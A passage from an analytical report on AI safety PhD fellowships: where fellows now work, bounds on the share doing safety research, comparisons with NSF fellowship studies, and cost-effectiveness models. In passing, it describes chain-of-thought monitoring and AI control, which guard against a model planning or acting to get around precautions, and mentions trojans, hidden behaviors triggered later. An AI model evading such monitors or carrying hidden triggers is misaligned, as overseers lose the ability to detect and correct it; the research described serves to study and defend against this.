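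Venues also changed, so a safety researcher without a fellowship would have found it easier to publish in 2023 than in 2018. The journal TMLR began publishing in 2022. It asks reviewers mainly whether the evidence supports a paper's claims, and less whether the results are exciting, so long surveys do well there. Seven of Casper's eight journal articles appeared in TMLR, and one of his papers was a finalist for its outstanding paper award, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Stephen Casper*. SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, first met in 2023.

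Some fellows also kept writing for forums. When Burns and his colleagues released the latent knowledge paper in December 2022, he published a companion post on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers. The post explained more fully than the conference paper did how the method might help people supervise systems that know more than they do. Casper published a series of posts on the forum in 2023 criticizing interpretability research, alongside his papers on the same subject. A count limited to reviewed work would miss these posts, where the two explained most directly why their research mattered.

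A narrower version of the claim is better supported. Safety researchers had been discussing both misgeneralized goals and hidden knowledge, largely outside the conferences, before Langosco published experiments on the first at ICML and Burns published experiments on the second at ICLR. These papers gave researchers with no interest in the forums something to test, and they soon found serious faults in Burns's work. Burns did this work while he was a fellow, but Langosco had done most of his before he received any Open Philanthropy funding.

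## Finding out where fellows work now

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) writes that its fellows have gone on to join "leading institutions", but neither it nor Open Philanthropy seems to have published a count of its fellows' jobs. The tally below is a first attempt at one and covers the 51 different people on the two funders' lists in August 2026, before FLI added its newest fellows.

The tally gives a post for 17 of the 51 fellows, and only the 2018 class is complete. Another 32 are marked "not checked" because nobody has looked them up individually. Most of them probably have a web page that names their employer. The last two, Usman Anwar and Cassidy Laidlaw, may still be doing their PhDs. The ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* describes Anwar as a student at Cambridge, but that was two years ago.

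### Sorting the posts

The tally records who employs each fellow and, separately, whether they work on safety. Both are needed because a professor may have no interest in safety and a company may employ someone to work only on safety. The employer can be a university, a frontier lab, another company, a nonprofit or a government. Frontier labs include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

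A job counts as safety work if the fellow or the employer describes it as making AI safe or aligned, or as finding and preventing dangerous behavior in advanced models. It is borderline if the description covers a related subject, such as interpretability or AI's effects on society, without mentioning such dangers. Any other job does not count. The fellow's studies do not affect the classification.

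Old web pages cause most of the mistakes in a count like this. FLI's list still places Erik Jenner and Erik Jones at Berkeley, though both have moved to frontier labs. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* has useful entries for three fellows, but elsewhere it describes a former student as someone who "will be starting" a professorship in July 2021. Bailey still called himself a first-year student in June 2026, two years after FLI chose him. The table therefore gives the date of the latest evidence for each post, or "undated" if that evidence has no date.

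| Class | Fellow | Post | Employer | Safety work? | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Felix Berkenkamp | Research scientist, Bosch | Other company | Borderline | April 2024 |
| 2018 | Noam Brown | Researcher, OpenAI | Frontier lab | No | July 2026 |
| 2018 | Ruth Fong | Lecturer, Princeton | University | Borderline | Undated |
| 2018 | Jon Gauthier | Postdoc, University of California, San Francisco | University | No | July 2026 |
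| 2018 | Michael Janner | Researcher, OpenAI | Frontier lab | No | March 2026 |
| 2018 | Chris Maddison | Assistant professor, Toronto | University | No | November 2026 |
| 2018 | Aditi Raghunathan | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | University | Yes | April 2026 |
| 2019 | Smitha Milli | Research scientist, Meta | Frontier lab | Borderline | Undated |
| 2019 | Adebayo, Gomez, Ilyas, Kalluri, Karamcheti, Lydia T. Liu, Simchowitz | Not checked | | | |
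| 2020 | Dami Choi | Technical staff, Transluce | Nonprofit | Yes | November 2026 |
| 2020 | Dan Hendrycks | Director, Center for AI Safety | Nonprofit | Yes | Undated |
| 2020 | Coleman, Ding, Fort, Henderson, Leqi Liu, Lyle, Perez, Tamkin | Not checked | | | |
| 2021 | Burns, Davis, Jagadeesan, Mu, Tan | Not checked | | | |
| 2022 | Stephen Casper | Assistant professor, Harvard | University | Yes | October 2026 |
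| 2022 | Adam Gleave | Chief executive, FAR AI | Nonprofit | Yes | Undated |
| 2022 | Erik Jenner | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Frontier lab | Yes | Undated (joined February 2025) |
| 2022 | Zhijing Jin | Assistant professor, Toronto | University | Yes | August 2026 |
| 2022 | Erik Jones | Researcher, Anthropic | Frontier lab | Yes | April 2025 |
| 2022 | Alexander Pan | Safety staff, xAI | Frontier lab | Yes | March 2026 |
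| 2022 | Anwar, Laidlaw | Not confirmed | | | |
| 2022 | Andriushchenko, Chen, Huang, Kunin, Langosco, Treutlein | Not checked | | | |
| 2023 on | Luke Bailey | PhD student, Stanford | Still a student | Yes | June 2026 |
| 2023 on | Duan, Jain, Moore, Oesterheld, Sharma, Yin | Not checked | | | |

Six of the 17 work at universities, six at frontier labs, three at nonprofits and one at another company, and one is still a student. None has a government job. Of the 16 other than Bailey, nine work on safety, three are borderline and four do something else.

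The borderline cases could easily be classified the other way. At the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence (*Our People*), Berkenkamp works on safe exploration, or keeping a machine within set limits while it learns by trial and error. This is safety in an engineer's sense, but the description doesn't mention advanced AI. Fong has a teaching post at Princeton University (*Ruth Fong*) and researches ways to understand AI models and to design models that people can interpret. Milli belongs to Meta's AI & Society group and studies systems that influence people and then learn from their reactions. One recent project measured the effects of Twitter's ranking algorithm.

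The evidence for putting Choi and Jones in the "yes" column is indirect. Choi's employer, Transluce, builds technology for understanding frontier AI systems, and MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt* lists misalignment and AI control among its chief executive's interests. Choi presumably works on something similar. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik Jones* (2025) gives only Jones's employer and the word "researcher", so Jones's classification is based on his papers. dblp's *Erik Jones* includes two preprints from 2026, one on drawing harmful abilities out of models despite their safeguards and one on testing the character of language models. The name is common, but the list also includes papers written with Jacob Steinhardt, whom Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jones* names as the fellow's adviser.

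### The share in academic safety research

A funder that can't trace all its fellows can't know exactly how many now do academic safety research, meaning work on AI safety in a university or public research institute post. It can still calculate the lowest and highest possible numbers.

Let N be the number of fellows, E the number known to be still enrolled, A the number known to do academic safety research, and U the number whose situation is unknown. Students have not yet chosen a career, so they come out of the total. The share is lowest if none of the unknown fellows does academic safety research, and highest if all of them do:

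A / (N − E) ≤ share ≤ (A + U) / (N − E)

N is 51, E is 1 (Bailey), A is 3 (Casper, Jin and Raghunathan), and U is 34. The lowest share is 3/50, or 6 percent, and the highest is 37/50, or 74 percent.

Some of the 34 must still be students, but the limits still hold. Moving a student from U to E takes one person out of the total, which raises the lower limit slightly and reduces the upper one. If Anwar, Laidlaw and the six unchecked fellows from FLI's later classes were all still enrolled, E would be 9, U would be 26, and the range would narrow to between 7 and 69 percent.

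This range is too wide to judge a program by. Its width is U / (N − E), or 68 percentage points, so finding one more person's job narrows it by two points. Narrowing it to ten points would mean looking up at least 29 more people, which might take a day. A funder could do it faster by asking its fellows once a year where they work.

Dividing 3 by the 16 fellows who have left their PhDs for known jobs gives 19 percent. That is a fair estimate only if the 16 resemble the fellows whose jobs are unknown, and they may not. Safety organizations published much of the evidence about the 16, and they are unlikely to mention a fellow who has gone into finance or drug discovery.

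The 2018 class doesn't have this problem because all seven fellows' current jobs are known. Only Raghunathan works in academic safety research, so the share is one in seven, or 14 percent. Counting Fong as well would raise it to two in seven, or 29 percent.

### How the rule changes the answer

The next table applies six rules to the same people. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible shares, as above.

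| Who counts | Fellows known to qualify | Share of the 2018 class | Share of the 16 known posts | Possible share of all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic safety researchers | 3 | 14% | 19% | 6–74% |
| The same, with borderline work | 4 | 29% | 25% | 8–76% |
| All academics | 6 | 57% | 38% | 12–80% |
| Academic safety researchers and lab safety staff | 6 | 14% | 38% | 12–80% |
| Anyone working on safety | 9 | 14% | 56% | 18–86% |
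| The same, with borderline work | 12 | 43% | 75% | 24–92% |

Of the seven fellows in the first class, four (57 percent) have university posts and one (14 percent) works on safety. A funder could accurately cite the first figure as the share who stayed in academia, and a critic could accurately cite the second. Among those with university posts, Gauthier studies how the brain processes language and Maddison studies how AI models acquire their abilities.

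Counting lab safety staff adds Jenner, Jones and Pan, which doubles the total from three to six. It doesn't change the total for the 2018 class, because that class's two members at frontier labs both work on making models more capable. Whether lab safety staff should count depends on the funder's purpose. Jenner would count as a success for a program meant to produce safety researchers, but not for one meant to produce independent critics or future professors. A rule that counts only people at universities and labs would miss Choi, Gleave and Hendrycks, who work for nonprofits.

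Whether Raghunathan counts as a safety researcher depends on the definition of safety, even though she seems to be an easy case. Her research project at Carnegie Mellon addresses "AI safety and security", according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. Her examples in that piece include self-driving cars that meet unexpected construction zones and recruitment systems biased against some groups. FLI's definition does not necessarily cover either kind of problem. Excluding her on that basis would leave no safety researchers in the 2018 class.

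Counting fellows' first jobs after the PhD instead of their present ones would probably raise the number of academics from six to seven, or 44 percent of the 16. The addition would be Milli, whose first job was probably at a university, since the Center for Human-Compatible AI mentions a postdoc on an early career grant from Open Philanthropy. Brown and Raghunathan would stay in the same categories. Brown moved from Meta to OpenAI, both companies, and Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* says that Raghunathan was a postdoc at Berkeley before Carnegie Mellon.

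A fellow's first job can depend on whether work done before finishing the doctorate counts. According to his CV, Maddison became a senior research scientist at DeepMind in 2018, two years before he finished his doctorate and joined Toronto. He therefore started at a frontier lab if any job counts, but at a university if only jobs after the degree do. Counting any job lowers the share of the 2018 class that started in academia from 57 to 43 percent. Casper was a research resident at the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) while a student at MIT, according to the Singapore Conference on AI, so he could count as having started in government.

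Jenner may have left his PhD early. He won the fellowship in 2022, when he was about to begin at Berkeley, and joined Google DeepMind less than three years later. MATS calls him a former PhD student but doesn't say whether he graduated. If he left without a degree, counting only graduates would lower the share of safety researchers of any kind from 9/16 (56 percent) to 8/15 (53 percent).

The tally includes everyone who held a fellowship, because counting only graduates could be badly misleading for a whole program, though omitting one person makes little difference. Frontier labs hire strong students before they finish, and if those students never graduate, a graduates-only count leaves them out and makes the program look more academic than it is. Pan was working at xAI in March 2026 while completing his degree. *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026) lists his thesis among Berkeley's for that year,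 but if he had left without submitting it, a count of graduates would have missed him too.

### Careers that mark out the range

Casper has moved from technical research toward government policy. FLI supported his PhD in computer science at MIT, and he now teaches at Harvard's school of public policy and is affiliated with its school of engineering. MATS's *Stephen Casper (Cas)* lists his subjects as safeguards, alignment training, and the policy and governance of AI. He also writes for the International AI Safety Report, in which researchers advise governments on the risks of AI, and is a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities.

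Raghunathan's career is closer to what funders of doctoral fellowships usually hope for, but classifying her by job would not show how mixed her research is. In *Principled Methods for Reliable AI at Scale*, a talk at Princeton in April, Raghunathan (2026) presented a way to predict a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data without labeled answers. She also described a training method that keeps what a model has memorized separate from what it has learned in general, so that developers can remove the memorized material later. Both have a clear use in safety. The last part of the talk was about making models more original in tasks such as scientific discovery, which would mostly make AI more capable.

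Maddison is a professor who works on something other than AI safety. He was a founding member of the project that produced AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at the board game Go. On his website, he asks how the structure of real-world data gives rise to a model's abilities, and describes plans to build AI for medicine and biology. A March 2026 copy of the University of Toronto's staff page lists him as on leave, though he still gave Toronto as his employer in November.

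Nevertheless, two of his six former PhD students went into safety: Choi, who became a fellow two years after him, and Daniel Johnson, who also works at Transluce. A funder that counts only its own fellows' jobs would give him no credit for training them. But Choi had another supervisor as well, and might have chosen the same career under different supervisors.

Gauthier's interests have moved a long way since he won the award. He wrote then that he and Open Philanthropy would support more interpretable and robust language systems, along with discussion of AI's short- and long-term risks. He joined a brain research laboratory in San Francisco in September 2023. He still examines what happens inside AI models, including speech models in a 2025 paper, but his aim is to learn about human language. His methods overlap with those of safety researchers who study interpretability, and some of his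 results may be useful to them.

80,000 Hours and FLI disagree most about jobs like Jenner's. He works on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team, which MATS's *Erik Jenner* describes as the company's main team for technical work on existential risk. He has worked on chain-of-thought monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second system can read that text for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. More broadly, he works on AI control, which means designing precautions that would hold even if a model tried to get around them. As a student he tested monitors that look at a model's internal activity, and he now does similar work with access to the company's own models. He has also advised more than a dozen junior researchers.

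Pan took the same path to xAI, which has a much weaker reputation for safety and received a failing grade in FLI's own index. His thesis, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, is about AI agents that pursue goals their operators did not intend. He works on safety at xAI and lists his interests as interpretability and the monitoring of agents. A safety researcher could plausibly do more good at a company that has few of them, or could find that nobody listens, and Pan's web page doesn't show which is true for him.

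After developing poker programs during his PhD, Brown worked at Meta, where he helped create CICERO, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level, according to TEDAI's *Noam Brown*. The Information (2026) still described him as an OpenAI researcher in July. He now works on reasoning models, which he explained in a Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026). Developers used to improve language models mainly by using more computation in training. Reasoning models also use more computation on each question, which gives them longer to work out an answer.

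Brown began his story with a defeat in 2015, when his group's program at Carnegie Mellon played 80,000 hands of poker against four leading professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hundred hands. His work fits the research interests that Open Philanthropy described when it chose him, so the funder has little basis for saying he changed direction. His work also has an unplanned connection to Jenner's, because reasoning in writing makes models more capable and gives monitors something to read.

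Janner is the other member of the 2018 class at OpenAI. Janner describes his subjects as large-scale language modeling, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT.

Aidan Gomez, from the class of 2019, is the best-known company founder among the fellows. As a student he co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2019 he co-founded Cohere, which builds language models and sells them to businesses. He remains "not checked" in the tally, because founding a company in 2019 doesn't show where he works in 2026. He would be hard to classify anyway, since some readers would call Cohere a frontier lab and others would not. Counting him as one person out of 51 also understates his effect, good or bad, because a founder's choices affect everyone the company hires.

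The same is true of founders of safety organizations. Gleave is chief executive and a co-founder of FAR AI, a nonprofit that tries out new approaches to alignment and helps the promising ones grow. In a Foresight Institute profile, he says an Open Philanthropy fellowship funded his PhD under Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Hendrycks, another Berkeley graduate, directs the Center for AI Safety. Both organizations also employ researchers who never held a fellowship.

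### Comparing the early classes with the later ones

If the fellows' careers followed the shift toward alignment in their stated interests, more of the later fellows should be working on safety. The table combines the 2022 fellows of both funders into one class of 14, and its last column uses the same method as before.

| Class | Fellows | On safety | Borderline | Not on safety | Still enrolled | Unknown | Possible share on safety |
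|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 14% |
| 2019–2021 | 23 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 9–96% |
| 2022 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 43–100% |
| 2023 on | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0–100% |

All six of the 2022 fellows with known posts work on safety, compared with one of the seven from 2018. The 2022 figure is probably too high, because the evidence for five of the six came from safety groups and meetings, and fellows who had left the field would have been harder to find. The lower limit of 43 percent avoids this bias by counting all eight missing fellows as having left both their PhDs and safety research. Even at that limit, the share working on safety would be well above that of the 2018 class.

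The gap could still be luck. If the eight missing fellows have all left safety, then 7 of the 21 people in the two classes work on it. Assigning those seven jobs at random would give the 2018 class one or none about 21 percent of the time. If all eight work on safety, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 7,000 tries. The strength of the comparison therefore depends on where those eight people work now, which anyone could look up. It also depends on how safety work is defined. If borderline cases count, the 2018 class rises to 43 percent, the same as the lower limit for 2022.

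Even a complete count would compare fellows who finished their PhDs at different times. Raghunathan completed hers in 2021, when few employers offered jobs in safety. Anthropic was founded that year. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, Transluce and xAI, which together now employ four of the 17 fellows with known posts, did not yet exist. Some of the 2018 fellows might have taken such jobs if they had graduated four years later.

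The later fellows have also had less time to develop other interests. Pan finished his PhD this year and Jenner has been at Google DeepMind for less than two years, while Gauthier and Maddison received their awards eight years ago. It would be fairer to compare fellows the same number of years after their awards, for example five. The class of 2022 will reach five years in the spring of 2027.

FLI's fellows deserve a separate look because FLI cares so much about where they work. Five of its fifteen are known to have left their PhDs. Casper and Jin became professors, and Jenner, Jones and Pan went to companies that FLI now names in its employment condition, though there is no sign that the class of 2022 had to accept it. All five work on safety, so FLI succeeded in choosing people who would stay with the subject, but it had less success in keeping them away from the labs. The balance between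 professors and lab employees could easily change once more is known about the other ten fellows, of whom nine have unknown posts and one is still a student.

### Cooperative AI fellows who have finished

CAIF chose its first class less than two years ago, and only one of its thirty fellows, Niklas Lauffer, is known to have finished a PhD. His research on training teams of agents appears in the previous section. NataliaFA (2026), posting for the foundation on the Effective Altruism Forum before Lauffer's June seminar, wrote that he had recently completed his degree at Berkeley and would join Google DeepMind as a research scientist.

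BAIR Blog's *2026 BAIR Graduate Showcase* (2026) confirms the job and describes his research as AI safety and reinforcement learning, particularly where several agents interact. His employer is a frontier lab, but neither source names his team, so the tally's second question can't yet be answered. He had held the fellowship for at most a year and a half. Two other members of his class who gave seminars for the foundation this spring, Nathaniel Sauerberg and Claude Formanek, were still at the universities of Texas and Cape Town.

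## Judging what the fellowship changed

Open Philanthropy selected 1 to 5 percent of applicants in its first four classes, so many of its fellows would have had good research careers without the award. Their achievements reflect both the effect of the fellowship and the skill of the people who selected them. Judging the program means estimating its counterfactual effect, the difference between what fellows did and what the same people would have done without it.

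Most of them would also have had money for a PhD, and in 2021 Bergal invited even students who already had funding to apply. The award may have let such a student change topic or stop teaching, or may only have raised their income. FLI's money was more likely to matter to current PhD students, who could apply only if they had no other funding for such work. People who applied before starting a degree did not have to meet that condition.

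Suppose that 60 of every 100 fellows end up working on safety, and that 50 of every 100 equally able and interested students do so without the award. The funder could truthfully report 60 successes, but the fellowship changed only 10 careers in every 100. The base rate, here 50 in 100, is the harder number to find out.

### Where other AI PhDs go

The best public figures on the jobs of new PhDs come from an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses that survey to track new AI PhDs. The table compares its figures with those for all of computing and for the 16 fellows known to have left their PhDs for jobs.

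| Group | People with known jobs | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs, 2022 | 362 | 22% | 77% |
| New AI PhDs, 2023 | 388 | 27% | 72% |
| New AI PhDs, 2024 | 442 | 33% | 65% |
| All new US computing PhDs, 2025 | 1,515 | 32% | 62% |
| Fellows, present job | 16 | 38% | 44% |
| Fellows in the 2018 class, present job | 7 | 57% | 43% |

In 2010, almost equal numbers of new AI PhDs went into industry and academia. Industry later drew far more of them, but from 2022 to 2024 the number going into industry hardly changed (280, then 288), while the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145. Academia accounted for 66 of the 80 additional graduates.

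This shift may already have reversed. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the latest edition of the survey behind Stanford's figures, covers degrees from the 2024–25 academic year. Among 63 departments that reported every year, academia's share of new computing PhDs fell from 40 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, and industry's rose from 55 to 61 percent. These figures cover every computing specialty, so the trend may differ for AI graduates.

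The AI percentages in the table leave out people who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other situation. Including them lowers industry's share for 2024 from 65 to 63 percent. The term "AI PhD" is also loosely defined. Elsewhere in its report, Stanford HAI counts about 6,000 new American PhDs in 2024 in majors related to AI software, which include applied mathematics. That is more than ten times the number of PhDs whose jobs the report tracks.

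The survey also has gaps. On average, 73 percent of American institutions respond, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). Those that do often don't know where their graduates went. The Computing Research Association has no job type for 578 of the 2,093 people who earned American computing doctorates in 2025, so academia's true share could be anywhere from 23 to 51 percent.

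With those cautions, the fellows look much like other AI graduates. Six of the 16 have university posts, and a random group of 16 people from the AI class of 2024 would include at least six academics about 43 percent of the time. The survey records first jobs, so the fellows' first jobs are a fairer comparison. Probably seven of those were academic, and a random group would include seven or more academics about a quarter of the time. The 2018 class looks more academic, but it has only seven members. In 2021, 30 percent of new AI PhDs went into academia, and at that rate one in eight groups of seven would include four or more academics.

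Even a larger gap would not have shown that the fellowship caused it. Most Open Philanthropy and FLI fellows came from four leading universities, while the national figures include every department that answered the survey. Students in the same research groups with similar early publications would provide a better base rate.

The survey also doesn't record whether graduates work on safety. Nine of the 16 fellows do, which must be far above the share among all AI PhDs, but Open Philanthropy and FLI selected applicants for their interest in the subject. The useful comparison is with students who had the same interest but did not win a fellowship.

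### Winners and near-misses

Researchers have made that kind of comparison for the Graduate Research Fellowship of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the country's largest fellowship program. It pays for three years of graduate study across science and engineering. NSF also publishes a list of honorable mentions, who got no money although its reviewers considered them worthy of the award. They make a far better comparison group than graduates in general because they applied for the same fellowship and nearly got it.

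In *Training across the academy*, Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021) compared 1,836 winners with 1,842 honorable mentions from 1995 to 2005. They first looked for pairs of the same gender who were in the same graduate department and had attended similar undergraduate colleges. They then matched the groups more closely on factors including whether students had already published and the gender of their advisers. They followed each student from five years before the award to ten years after.

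The fellowship had modest benefits:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of winning |
|---|---|
| Finishing the PhD | 2.5 percentage points more likely |
| First job as a postdoc | 5.7 points more likely |
| First job in academic research | 4.3 points more likely |
| First job on the tenure track | No clear effect |
| Journal articles | 0.6 more, averaged over the following ten years |
| Articles, conference papers, books and chapters | 0.7 more, averaged the same way |
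| Citations per article | 4.5 more |

The publication estimates are averages over a decade in which the gap between winners and honorable mentions widened. By the end, winners had published an average of 5.9 articles, compared with 4.6 for honorable mentions. Winners also had about a fifth more co-authors.

Graddy-Reed and colleagues found that fellowship winners were 4 percentage points more likely to publish with their advisers, even though the advisers no longer paid their stipends. The advisers may have had more time for research because they needed less grant money, or they may have been keen to work with students who cost them little. Either explanation is encouraging for a safety fellowship, because its fellows need a supervisor's help as much as other students do.

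In the earlier *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program*, Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues (2014) reported survey answers from 7,014 fellows and 3,199 honorable mentions chosen between 1994 and 2011, a response rate of 78 percent. NSF's reviewers had sorted the best applicants into a top group and a second group. Everyone with an honorable mention came from the second group, so the team left out the top group when estimating the fellowship's effects and weighted the remaining people by how likely they had been to win, given their backgrounds.

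Fellows were more likely than honorable mentions to finish a PhD within ten years, though those who finished did so no faster. Fellows also reported more freedom to choose their own research projects. After graduate school, they published more papers and won more grants. As students, however, they reported fewer opportunities for training in research and teaching, and they applied for fewer grants. Bartolone and colleagues suggested that NSF consider relaxing its limits on research assistantships, because fellows were missing the chance to work on professors' larger projects.

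Neither study is an experiment. Reviewers read reference letters and research plans that the researchers could not match on, and may have correctly identified some of the better scientists, which would make the fellowship look more effective than it was. Applicants can also list an honorable mention on a CV, and any help it gave them would make the fellowship look less effective than it was. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

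### Why the results may not carry over

NSF's fellows were mostly beginners. Only 7 percent of the students in the 2021 study had published anything before they applied, whereas Raghunathan, Hendrycks, Gleave and Casper had all published at main conferences before the year of their awards. This difference may matter a great deal, because an earlier study of life scientists, summarized by Graddy-Reed and colleagues, found that students with no previous publications accounted for most of the gain.

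The 2021 study also looked separately at the most productive tenth of students in each broad field. Among them, winning did not increase the number of publications, and there was only weak evidence of more citations. But the researchers picked out these students by their publications over the whole period, including the years after the award, so the comparison would miss any effect the fellowship had in moving students into the top tenth. Twelve percent of winners reached the top tenth, compared with 7 percent of honorable mentions.

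Applicants' alternatives also differed. A chemist who did not get an NSF fellowship around 2000 usually took a research or teaching assistantship. A machine learning student who did not get an Open Philanthropy fellowship in 2021 might have had an assistantship, a company fellowship, FLI's award or a job offer that paid several times the stipend. More alternatives tend to make any one award less important to whether a student can do research at all, though they could make it more important to the choice of research if the other offers are all tied to particular topics.

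Safety funders care most about that last effect, and the NSF studies barely address it. NSF wanted good scientists in many fields, so it neither gained nor lost when a fellow moved from one respectable topic to another. Neither evaluation examined whether the award moved people toward a particular problem. The finding that fellows felt freer to choose their projects is relevant, but a safety fellow could use the same freedom to leave safety research.

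Open Philanthropy also brought its fellows together regularly as a small group, which NSF mostly didn't do. One NSF winner whom Graddy-Reed and colleagues surveyed complained that there was "no peer support or networking among the awardees". If regular contact with other safety researchers keeps students in the field, the NSF results would understate the effect a fellowship like Open Philanthropy's can have.

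### The cost of a changed career

Open Philanthropy's five grants come to $8.71 million, or about $215,000 for each of its 40 or 41 fellows. Dividing that by the share of fellows whose careers changed gives the cost of each change:

cost per changed career = cost per fellow ÷ (share of fellows working on safety − base rate)

| Share of careers changed | Number among 41 fellows | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
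| One in two | About 20 | $430,000 |
| One in five | About 8 | $1.1 million |
| One in ten | About 4 | $2.2 million |
| One in twenty | About 2 | $4.3 million |

Nobody has measured the share, but the NSF result suggests roughly how small it could be for academic careers. If Open Philanthropy's fellowship also raised the chance of a first job in academic research by 4.3 percentage points, it produced about two more academic researchers among 41 fellows, at nearly $5 million each. The program might have done much better than that, for the reasons above. But dividing the budget by the four professors in the 2018 class would not give the cost of each additional professor, because some of them might have become professors without the fellowship.

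The true cost was somewhat higher than $215,000. Adding FLI's half of the five shared fellowships, at the average rate, brings it to about $225,000, which still excludes the time Open Philanthropy's staff spent reading applications. But some of the money probably helped people outside the program. University administrators told Bartolone and colleagues that NSF's fellowships freed departmental money for other students. When a fellow gives up a stipend from a professor's robotics grant, the professor can hire somebody else to work on robots. This benefits science, but a safety funder would not count it.

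A fellowship can also be useful without changing a recipient's career. A student who would have worked on safety anyway may do it better without teaching duties, or may choose a more ambitious topic. Others may have gone into safety and then left for a well-paid job that the award helped them get, which counts against the program. A full accounting would include all of these effects, but the table includes only cases where the fellowship brought someone into safety work.

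### An attempt to put a value on research time

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, published a model for comparing programs that bring people into the field. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, defined as a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (defense against adversarial examples). A PhD student's year counts for a tenth of a scientist's, work on a topic ten times as relevant counts for ten times as much, and research loses 20 percent of its value for each year of delay.

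The model calculates a program's benefit as the total with the program minus the counterfactual total without it. As a benchmark, it includes a hypothetical $250,000 grant that funds one PhD student for five years. Open Philanthropy offered the same amount, in stipend and research money, to someone who won a fellowship before starting a degree.

The calculation assumes that the student is ten times as able as the average researcher and works on trojans, which are harmful behaviors hidden in a model until something triggers them. The center rates that topic as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, so each year starts with a value of 100. Counting a student as a tenth of a scientist reduces that to 10, and lower productivity during the PhD roughly halves it. Five such years are worth about 25, which the discount for delay roughly halves. With more exact numbers, the result is 8.7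 units, or 35 per million dollars. The same method gives 170 per million for hiring an equally exceptional scientist for one year at $500,000, and 340 for stipends for undergraduates doing safety research.

The benchmark assumes that, without the grant, the PhD student would certainly work on something irrelevant to safety. If the grant changes the topic for only one student in five, the benefit falls from 8.7 units to 1.7. But the benchmark also leaves out any benefit after the funding ends. A fellow who went on to work as a scientist would be worth ten times as much per year as a PhD student. Even at half of peak productivity and after five years of discounting, the first year after the PhD would be worth about 16 units (100 × 0.5 × 0.8⁵), nearly twice as much as the whole doctorate.

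The discount rate matters even more. At 20 percent a year, an endless career that begins five years from now is worth only 1.6 years of the same person's work today (0.8⁵ ÷ 0.2). At the model's price of $500,000 for a scientist's year, that much research would cost about $820,000 today. At this discount rate, a fellowship would have to change about one career in four to be as good a purchase as hiring a scientist now. For someone who thinks research in ten years will be just as valuable as research today, a changed career of 20 years would be worth $10 million at the same price.

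A funder in 2018 could reasonably have taken the longer view. That is harder to justify now that many researchers expect AI to do much of their work within a few years. However, the center noted that others might prefer later research because it can use more advanced models.

The model's inputs are mostly guesses. The center took them from a survey of practitioners and from its own staff, and wrote that many followed only "a short moment of thought". It acknowledged that reasonable disagreement about which topics are relevant could change a program's value a thousandfold. The center was also scoring some of its own programs, though it gave its summer course a poor mark, 19 units per million dollars. The results are too uncertain to rank a fellowship against its alternatives. The structure is still useful, because a funder who uses it has to write down what they think students would have done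 without the money.

### What people say changed

Asking people what influenced them is easier than finding a comparison group. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people what had led them to what it calls longtermist work, which aims to improve the far future, including by reducing the risks of AI. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, reported that when people named their largest influences, about 40 percent of the credit went to organizations, 30 percent to particular people they had talked to, 15 percent to books and other writing, and 10 percent to local groups and discussion forums. Some individuals had as much influence through advice and introductions as whole organizations did.

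This somewhat supports Open Philanthropy's decision to bring fellows together once or twice a year. If conversations change careers, the gatherings may have mattered more than the last $10,000 of stipend. But the published findings do not report on the fellowship separately, and most of the influences people reported probably dated from 2015 to 2018, when the program had barely begun.

Rose pointed out that the survey was also biased, because Open Philanthropy mostly invited people whom it or its advisers already considered promising. The answers are therefore largely success stories and contain little about people who started toward this work and gave up. A survey of fellows would have the same bias if only those still working on AI safety replied.

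Individual accounts can show how an award affects a recipient even when they can't show how common that effect is. Cecil Abungu said clearly how he would otherwise have paid for his doctorate, but his comment concerns one of the later individual grants. Graddy-Reed and colleagues surveyed winners and honorable mentions of NSF's fellowship. Of those who commented, 63 percent described benefits, 31 percent were neutral and 7 percent described drawbacks. One winner said the fellowship made riskier research possible and helped secure a faculty job. Another winner's department did not support the proposed research. One person with an honorable mention was glad not to have won, because having to raise money had taught them independence.

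People are bad at judging what they would have done in other circumstances, and fellows have a reason to give answers that favor their funder. Their answers are more useful when the funder can check them against what happened to people who did not get the fellowship.

### An evaluation a funder could run

Before choosing a new class, a funder could ask every finalist to complete a short questionnaire about what they expected to do with and without the fellowship: whether they would start or continue the PhD, who would pay for it, which topic and supervisor they would choose, and where they hoped to work afterwards. Staff not involved in the selection would keep the answers sealed until the decisions were final. Otherwise applicants would have reason to exaggerate how much they needed the money.

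The funder would then record which finalists it found hardest to separate. If 20 of them were about equally good and there were ten places, it could choose among them by lottery. This would remove the main weakness of the NSF studies, because chance alone would decide who won. Funders who dislike lotteries could keep the reviewers' scores and compare people just above and just below the funding cutoff.

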